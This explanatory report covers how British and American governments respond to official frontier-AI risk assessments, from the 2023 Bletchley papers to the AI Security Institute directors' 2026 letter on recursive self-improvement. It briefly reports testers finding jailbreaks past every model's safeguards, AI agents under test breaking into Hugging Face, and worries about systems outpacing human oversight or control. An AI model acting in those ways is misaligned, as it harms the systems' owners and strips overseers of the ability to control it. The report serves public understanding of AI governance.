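# How governments receive and discount official assessments of frontier AI risk

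## What is an official assessment of frontier AI risk, and who produces them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These are currently mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Since 2023, governments have employed experts to assess what these systems can do, what they might do within a few years, and what harm could result. Ministers receive the findings as test results, reports and letters. Politicians then endorse, soften or ignore them, and in at least one case have told the experts to stop publishing.

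The working definition of frontier AI comes from the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in October 2023 for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It covers general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. As those models improve, the threshold rises. Officials now test different models from the ones they had in mind in 2023, so an old assessment can be right about the models it covered and still be out of date. The definition also leaves out narrow systems, however powerful, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

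### Assessments, forecasts and company statements

An official assessment is a statement about AI risk that a government or an intergovernmental body writes or commissions. People often confuse it with an independent expert forecast, in which someone outside government and the AI companies estimates what will happen and by when, or with a company's statement about its own product. On 30 November 2026, for instance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV. Amodei knew more about that model than almost anyone, and his company had more to gain or lose from it.

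In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, government scientists wrote that many of the experts who claimed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work) was imminent had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not see inside the models. They thought it "highly likely" that the need to attract investment and users influenced what industry figures said, both in private and in public.

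Official assessments nevertheless rely partly on forecasts and company claims. The Government Office for Science, which did the research for the annex, consulted more than 50 experts, some of them at frontier companies. Their forecasts for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and also included "never". The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on new work by the Forecasting Research Institute, and its reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A minister who quotes an official document may therefore be indirectly quoting a guess by an AI company employee. The document is official because a public body chose the question and is responsible for how the work was done.

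### Britain's AI Security Institute

Some official bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), do their own testing. AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit because, by its own account, responsible action required technical expertise "in the heart of government". *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by the technology trade association techUK, reports that the government gave the institute its current name in February 2025 and strengthened its focus on security risks, including those that bear on national security.

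The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release to find out how much they help someone mounting a cyberattack, how well their safeguards hold up, and whether they can carry out AI research on their own, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The institute continued its research on control and alignment (whether a system reliably behaves as its makers intend) after it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

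AISI is part of the government, which gives it access that outside researchers lack. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and a former team lead at OpenAI, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI's position gives ministers some say over what the public sees. No 10 published the directors' November 2026 warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), on the day the prime minister used it in Parliament.

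AISI also depends on collaboration with the companies for early access to their models, which it counts among its resources, along with its budget and computers. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's press release about that hearing, the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), an article in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

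### The American counterpart

The American body has had three names. Under President Biden it was the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described in its headline as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Probably around the end of September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre, last modified its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and the new name had appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* by 12 October.

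CAISI's work resembles AISI's. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Some testing can take place in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies.

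NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact within the government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses rival countries' systems and represents American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same small office therefore measures the dangers of AI systems and defends their makers against foreign rules. The word "demonstrable" also matters, because a tester can show that a model helps with a cyberattack today, but it is much harder to show in advance that a later model will escape its operators' control. AISI's remit explicitly includes that risk, which is missing from the American list of examples.

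The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It has no permanent director. One director lasted days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, though testing continued internally, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The centre may not have stopped publishing entirely, since its page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the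 White House had since become the centre's informal supervisor.

### The international panels

The *International AI Safety Report* is a synthesis of published research and involves no testing of its own. Governments meeting at Bletchley asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominate members to an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The writing team, led by Bengio, has full discretion over the text.

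The report is independent but has close ties to the British state. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, a Quebec research institute, and the report is Crown property. Still, no government can remove a paragraph it dislikes, a protection the American centre lacks. In return, Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They intend the report to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

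The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers a wider subject. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues dropped those topics in 2026 to focus on frontier risks. They describe the report as a complement to assessments of broader concerns such as human rights and fairness, including the UN panel's. A government that wants an international view of whether AI systems might escape control will therefore find it more easily in their report than in the panel's work.

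### What the October 2023 papers contain

The two British papers of October 2023 show the form such documents tend to take. They begin with what current models can and cannot do, then turn to dangers. The UK government's annex names mass disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, easier access to harmful information, and harmful or biased decisions. It also presents five scenarios for 2030, which differ in how capable the systems are, who owns and can access them, the safety measures around them, geopolitics and public attitudes. Policymakers are meant to test their proposals against all five. Because such scenarios are not predictions, it is hard to judge afterwards whether they were right or wrong.

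The scientists were more certain about some claims than others. They thought it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided that developers continued to have access to data, computing power, money and skills. They would not say which capabilities would arrive or when, and they called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. They wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned, misused or badly controlled. In the next sentence they added that many experts see this as highly unlikely, because the systems would have to outpace countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. Both sentences are fair, but a politician could give quite different impressions of the risk by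 quoting only one or the other.

The overarching risk in the discussion paper is a loss of trust in AI, which would deny people the technology's benefits. Ranking this above cyberattacks is odd, and it gives a minister who wants to promote AI a comfortable way to talk about danger.

The annex is labelled "Not a statement of government policy" under its title. In its discussion paper, the UK government states that the document "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of the eight expert reviewers. A few paragraphs later, however, the paper includes the sentence "The UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed." The government therefore endorsed the need for research but none of the paper's other conclusions.

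### Why governments publish under disclaimers

The annex says it was published to build a shared understanding, without setting out a policy, and in the hope that readers would challenge its conclusions. There were probably other reasons, which the papers don't state. The science was disputed, and the discussion paper acknowledges that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. A disclaimer lets people who disagree comment on the same draft without endorsing it. It also lets civil servants write "existential threat" before any cabinet has taken a position. In the international case, it is hard to see how 30 governments with different policies could have nominated experts if the text committed them to anything.

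The same label lets ministers distance themselves from a report. They can commission it, present it at a summit and take credit for being serious, then respond to any awkward sentence by saying it was never the government's view. Bengio and colleagues attach a broader disclaimer, which says their text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government, although the chair accepts ultimate responsibility.

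Discounting a report means giving it less weight than its authors ask for. A disclaimer counts as discounting only when an official uses it as the reason for doing nothing.

### The stages of reception

Reception covers what officials, politicians and the public do with an assessment once they have it. For governments it helps to separate four stages.

- **Acknowledgement:** someone in authority shows in public that they know the assessment exists and what is in it.
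- **Endorsement:** that person states its conclusion as their own.
- **Money or staff:** the government pays for something it would not otherwise have paid for, or assigns people to the problem.
- **Binding rules:** a law or regulation obliges developers to do something, with a consequence if they do not.

The stages need not come in order. Britain was funding a taskforce on frontier AI before the Bletchley summit. But each stage usually requires more from a government than the one before, so it is better evidence that the government believes what it has read.

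Discounting can happen at any of them, or even before the first, when officials keep an assessment from publication and outsiders cannot tell what the officials are failing to respond to. A government can also stay silent after publication, which is easier to notice but just as effective, and it then avoids having to explain which finding it doubts.

Officials can also discount an assessment more politely, by praising it. In his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that he was "delighted to present" it, thanked the contributors and looked forward to security, opportunity and growth. He named none of the specific dangers described in its second chapter. He acknowledged the report warmly but did not endorse any particular finding. If nothing follows such praise, the findings have received less weight than the compliments suggest.

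Governments can also spend money instead of acting, because the easiest response to an alarming assessment is often to commission another. They can also leave rules voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management initiatives for frontier AI were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements.

Whether a government has discounted an assessment depends on what the assessment called for. The discussion paper of October 2023 concluded that more research was necessary, and Britain then paid for a great deal of it. By that measure the government gave the paper about the right weight, even without a law. The annex implied a need for more, since it warned that risky capabilities could develop quickly enough to outpace efforts to contain them. Discounting is not always a mistake, because the assessment may be wrong or a minister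 may have good evidence against it. But others can show that a minister's reason is wrong only if the minister gives one, rather than staying silent or just praising the assessment.

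## How has the British government responded to warnings from its own experts?

British ministers first talked publicly about human extinction from AI in response to a warning from outside the government. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Downing Street the week before. Sunak replied that the government was looking "very carefully" at the question, but did not say whether he agreed with the signatories. Two months earlier his ministers had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law, and he did not reopen that decision.

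### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Within days, Matt Clifford, a government adviser and investor who was helping Sunak set up the AI taskforce, went further. He told TalkTV that in about two years models might be powerful enough to help people mount biological or cyber attacks that would kill many humans, though not all. Newspapers led with the deaths and the two years. Clifford then complained that the headlines had lost the nuance and that experts held a wide range of views. His complaint had some merit, because he was describing what a model might enable an attacker to do, and the headlines made it sound close to a date for a catastrophe. When no catastrophe happens by such a date, people remember a false alarm, even if the claim about capability was correct.

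Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, told a conference in Westminster later that month that anyone who talked only about the end of humanity in a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing, for example in medical research. He complained that extinction took attention away from everything else, which could be true even if the warning were correct. He did not deny the danger or estimate how likely it was.

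In a speech on 26 October, as his officials released their papers on frontier AI, Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and he did not want to be alarmist. Britain would not "rush to regulate", he said, because it is hard to write sensible laws for something that nobody fully understands. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the same reasoning, saying that governments would develop effective regulation only once they understood the technology better. This is a respectable argument for waiting, but it doesn't indicate when to stop, because officials can always understand a fast-changing technology better than they do now.

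At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also backed what became the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned as the summit's host. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later reminded the chair of the Commons science committee of this.

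Sunak also left behind an institute with its own testers. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By then he was a senior adviser to one of those companies, Anthropic. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted that his policies could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic, but it did not think anyone could reasonably see the post as a reward for them.

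### The Lords committee and Labour's promised law

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told the government that it was paying too much attention to the most extreme dangers of AI. In its report *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said it wanted ministers to spend more time on nearer problems, such as cheaper cybercrime and the use of copyrighted work to train models. It also worried that officials who relied on a small circle of industry experts might fall into groupthink.

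The committee gave time frames for its scepticism, which few critics had done. It thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, a period ending in February 2027, and highly likely that none would within ten. It considered an AI disaster that killed thousands of people in Britain unlikely within three years but would not rule it out. This is the most useful kind of discounting because readers can check the reasons and the dates.

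Labour won the general election that July and promised in the King's Speech to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Nobody had settled what such a law should do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepted that ministers might start with a narrow bill on AI safety, but argued that the bill should aim to build up regulators' capacity and the science of public-safety risks. It also called for a clear roadmap for wider AI legislation to accompany any narrow bill.

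### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said in its press release that the institute would study risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus "on bias or freedom of speech". Transformer's newsletter that day, *The AI Security era has begun*, cited Politico's comparison of the institute's website before and after the change. References to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare had been removed. The institute had previously given "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models, but now referred to keeping the public "safe and secure".

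People disagreed about whether this was a retreat. Transformer's writer thought that ministers were mainly trying to please the new Trump administration, but that dropping work on ethics and bias had sharpened the focus on catastrophic risk. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more critical. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it pointed to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and intelligence uses of AI. It argued that frontier systems themselves threaten national security because they have security flaws that attackers can exploit.

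For warnings about loss of control, at least, Transformer's reading fits the evidence better. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said on the day that it still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the first *International AI Safety Report* in his letter to Parliament about the renamed institute. He wrote that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore it. This was a clearer endorsement of an expert finding than Sunak had given in May 2023. But the government removed discrimination from the institute's remit without disputing the findings of those who had warned about it.

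Kyle also made a firmer promise to *The Times* that month, saying the government would turn its voluntary testing agreements into law and require leading AI companies to submit their models for testing before release. He was confident that Trump would not object.

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes mixed findings. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets around a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But they had found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier, and the length of the cyber tasks they could finish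 without human help was doubling roughly every eight months. Early signs of autonomous behaviour had appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had caused harm spontaneously.

Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed AISI's report for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the debate. He did not say what the government would do about the eight-month doubling, and AISI had deliberately made no policy recommendations for him to accept or reject. The headline about improving safeguards was accurate, but someone who read nothing else could have missed that the testers had got past every safeguard.

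By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The length of task a model can handle grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

Ministers responded in April with *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They told companies that new models were becoming capable of work that had once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, stated this finding as their own view. Writing to the likely victims of AI-assisted attacks was sensible as far as it went, since a company can patch its systems much faster than a government can pass a law, but the letter put no new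 duty on the developers of the models.

### Burnham's first months

Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) predicted that Burnham might be less vocal about technology than Starmer. Before the handover, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the new team was not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority in itself. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment the week Burnham took office, expected him to struggle to balance his domestic plans against a harsher international situation.

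By then, MPs were pressing the government harder than the government was pressing AI companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, whether the rules for reporting such events were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The committee also expressed concern about Matt Clifford, who had warned about deadly AI-assisted attacks in 2023 and had since taken a global lobbying role.

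MPs also had difficulty getting to speak to the government's experts. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting with AISI in July. On 7 September the committee's chair wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, to complain that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The committee had waited almost two months to meet a publicly funded institute about a subject that MPs considered urgent, though the delay does not prove that ministers were hiding anything.

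Senior ministers addressed the warnings in September, when several heads of American AI companies were calling for more government oversight and President Trump was dismissing fears about AI as a hoax. LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks* carried extracts from a speech that Louise Haigh, the First Secretary and in effect the deputy prime minister, was due to give at the Trades Union Congress in place of Burnham. She planned to say that ministers must "heed the warnings" of the people building the most advanced systems and cooperate with other countries on public safety.

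Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told BBC Breakfast that the government should be neither complacent nor "hyperbolic" and that people should have confidence in Britain's safeguards. He also conceded that most frontier technology came from the United States and China, which he called "a difficult situation".

The two ministers' statements were compatible, but neither committed the government to much. Haigh promised to listen to warnings but did not say which she believed. Reynolds rejected exaggeration without naming any claim he considered exaggerated. His confidence in Britain's safeguards was hard to reconcile with his remark about where the technology comes from, because AISI could test foreign models before release only if their makers cooperated.

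### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the last week of November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, and forced it to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", according to the Associated Press story on WSOC-TV. The authorities had not yet established who was behind it. 10 Downing Street's press release was more cautious, stating that investigations were continuing and that the "speed and nature" of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI. Speed is some evidence of AI use, but skilled criminals with ordinary automated tools can also work quickly.

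Burnham also said that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That count depends partly on how readily investigators label an attack as AI-assisted, and they were probably looking harder by November than in May. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, had also told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

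The attack and the letter that followed concern different dangers. Criminals who use a model to break into a ministry are misusing a tool that does what they ask. AISI's directors were mainly writing about AI companies handing more and more of their own research to AI systems. The disruption to DWP is therefore not evidence for the directors' central claim, although it probably made MPs and the public more receptive to it.

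### What AISI's directors told the prime minister

de Zoete and Burnikell dated their letter 29 November 2026. They told Burnham that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that in turn build better ones, had "come a lot closer in recent months". Existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", they wrote, and there was no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

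The most detailed press account is in the business publication Inc. Russia. It describes an argument in several steps, starting with how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic reported that in August its Claude models did the main part of the work on 26 per cent of its research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of the company's research. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that each day did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model fully autonomously.

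If this continues, AI systems might eventually design their own successors, and changes that used to take years could happen much faster. The directors thought automation could speed up progress significantly as early as 2027.

The danger exists even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than a company's staff can review, the company has to use other AI systems as reviewers, and whatever they miss can affect how the next generation of models behaves. People could then lose effective oversight while still formally approving every step. This half of the argument is more persuasive because it requires only that output grow faster than the number of competent reviewers, which the OpenAI figures suggest was already happening.

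Outsiders might also find out late, because companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report, added that the directors believed signs of recursive self-improvement might become available only after it had begun. If so, Sunak's plan to understand the technology before regulating it becomes much riskier, because the understanding could come too late.

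According to Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that their conclusions were conjecture and that they did not know when AI development would accelerate or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow it down. So could current models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, which are common in research.

They also admitted that much of their data came from the developers' own internal assessments, which is a serious weakness. In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic had acknowledged using its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The OpenAI figure measures how much work agents do, and someone can supervise six days' worth of agent work without getting six days' worth of useful results. The directors also relied on what the agents cost. At OpenAI's list prices, the researchers' use of agents in September came to about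 twice their pay, excluding shares. That shows the company values the agents, or is at least willing to use a great many of them, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the research is going.

Some independent evidence came from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, which studied Anthropic from the inside in the same period. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Hyperdimensional's writer, who works at OpenAI, thinks that fear of recursive self-improvement has become "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified",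 but accepts that people should keep control over how AI systems develop their successors. The METR study supports the first step of the directors' argument, that research is speeding up, but does not establish that oversight will fail.

With these qualifications, the letter is a warning about a trend and about how little outsiders can check. It contains no forecast that AI will escape human control. De Zoete and Burnikell planned to follow it within weeks with draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, disclosing automated research and managing risk. Developers currently set their own limits on how much danger is acceptable in their products, and outsiders often cannot verify whether they keep to them.

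### Burnham's response

Burnham cited the letter on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and No 10 published it that afternoon at his request. He had already spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and had been talking to AISI over the preceding days. The letter was therefore probably a formal statement of what he had already heard, which he could show to Parliament.

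Burnham read out the directors' conclusion, including its caveat about uncertainty, but his own words were stronger. He told the committee that "we're at the tipping point" at which AI could become a technology that causes significant harm, whereas the directors had described a possibility about which they were highly uncertain. Politicians usually discount expert warnings by softening them, but the prime minister strengthened this one. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* went further still, quoting the sentence from the letter without the words about uncertainty. Burnham did balance his warning by saying that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist, almost exactly as Sunak had done three years earlier.

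He called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI must serve the public good, in fields such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

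Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until then. In the meantime, he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, AISI would offer its expertise to other countries, and King Charles would host a meeting at the palace on principles for AI. AISI would also publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami.

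The first three guardrails correspond closely to problems in the letter. The fourth is so broad that any government could sign it without changing anything. Even the first is hard to put into practice. A treaty can oblige a company to keep its models under control, but de Zoete and Burnikell had just told him that nobody has reliable evidence of how to control much more capable systems.

Later that week, a Times Radio interviewer asked Narayan more bluntly whether he agreed with an AI expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied. He then moved quickly to what he called the "most chronic risk", that Britain would again depend on technology built elsewhere, and argued that the country could reduce its risks in the long term only if it built AI itself, "shaped by our values". This is a case for industrial policy,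 but it does little to answer the question, since a system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if it were built in Britain. His answer still went well beyond the praise he had given the *Trends Report* a year before.

The main criticism of Burnham was that he had been slow. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the DWP attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". Ough gave him some credit for changing his mind, "but it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". The *Financial Times* described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply only to Burnham. AISI had published its eight-month doubling time and then shortened it while Starmer was still in office. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue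 had grown in importance since July.

### What the government has paid for and what it has legislated

Britain's spending suggests that the government has taken its experts more seriously than ministers' speeches imply. The taskforce began in 2023 with £100 million, and the institute that grew out of it has kept its funding through two changes of prime minister and a change of name. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. No 10 listed the new money alongside its response to the directors' letter, but the letter cannot have prompted most of it, because a Budget takes months to prepare. No 10 did not break down the £500 million. Better defences for hospitals would be welcome whatever happens at the frontier, but they do not slow a company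 that is automating its own research.

The government's legislative response has been much more limited. Burnham's government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centres and managed IT providers into scope, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall on the organisations that attackers target. No 10 described none that would require an AI developer to test a model or disclose how much of its research it had automated. Even after the DWP attack, the bill did not clearly cover government services, though ministers proposed an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

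Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argued in ITPro that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country, because companies are unlikely to open up voluntarily. A developer might respond by no longer offering its models in Britain, which would leave AISI with less access than it has now, but that access is already uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in the Commons, the prime minister acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The law that Kyle promised in February 2025 would have required Anthropic to submit the model for testing before releasing it, but without that law AISI can only ask for access.

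## How has the United States government responded?

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the threats it monitors. Its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, issued the request. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives officials technical briefings on AI, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The company's founders, who had been briefing officials since 2021, said many of those officials had agreed that the risks were significant but said another department was responsible for them.

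### The Gladstone report

Gladstone published the result, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. In it, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) described two dangers. Someone could use AI as a weapon, for example to carry out a catastrophic cyber or biological attack, or a system could become so capable that its makers could no longer contain it. In the worst case, they wrote, the most advanced systems could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". They had spent thirteen months on the report and talked to more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and safety organisations.

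Some of Gladstone's evidence was thin. It asked experts at leading AI companies for private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ran from 4 to 20 per cent, as Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, and Gladstone described them as informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but this counts only slightly against the experts, since even a 20 per cent chance implies an uneventful year four times out of five. The government still couldn't do much with the estimates, because it could not identify or question the people who gave them.

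The report recommended that the government begin with emergency measures and then replace them with law. The president would set up an observatory to track the technology, impose temporary safeguards on developers and control the supply of advanced chips. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license AI development, and would make companies liable under criminal and civil law for the damage their systems caused. Later, treaties and an international agency would extend the rules abroad.

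Harris and colleagues decided how strict the rules should be by using a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best in existence. The longer it takes, the more warning officials have. Their example rules aimed to make matching GPT-4, then one of the leading models, take 18 months even under worst-case assumptions. They proposed that Congress ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, and suggested that the limit might be just above what GPT-4 had needed. They also wanted officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can use to run it), possibly with prison sentences.

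The proposals were drastic, and the authors admitted that the degree of risk was highly uncertain and that some of their recommendations might be flawed. They argued that when harm could be severe and irreversible, a government should leave a wide margin of safety. But unless the new agency had raised it, a limit just above GPT-4 would probably have stopped companies from training most of the models that officials were testing two years later, and so prevented whatever good those models did.

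The first page of the report carried a disclaimer, much like the British ones, that the contents did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and a department official repeated this to Egan. The department did not answer TIME's questions, including whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list, which was the reason for commissioning the report. A White House spokesperson called President Biden's executive order on AI the most significant action any government had taken. Biden had signed that order in October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered its report, so citing it hardly addressed the claim that existing measures were inadequate.

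Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban on large training runs without some "exogenous shock". The government did not adopt it. In June 2024 Gladstone AI (2024) took a shorter guide to Congress, urging members to explore licensing, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Mark Beall, a co-author, had by then left to start a political action committee that hoped to get an AI safety law passed by the end of the year. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

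### Vance's speech in Paris

Biden's order had required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before releasing them. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

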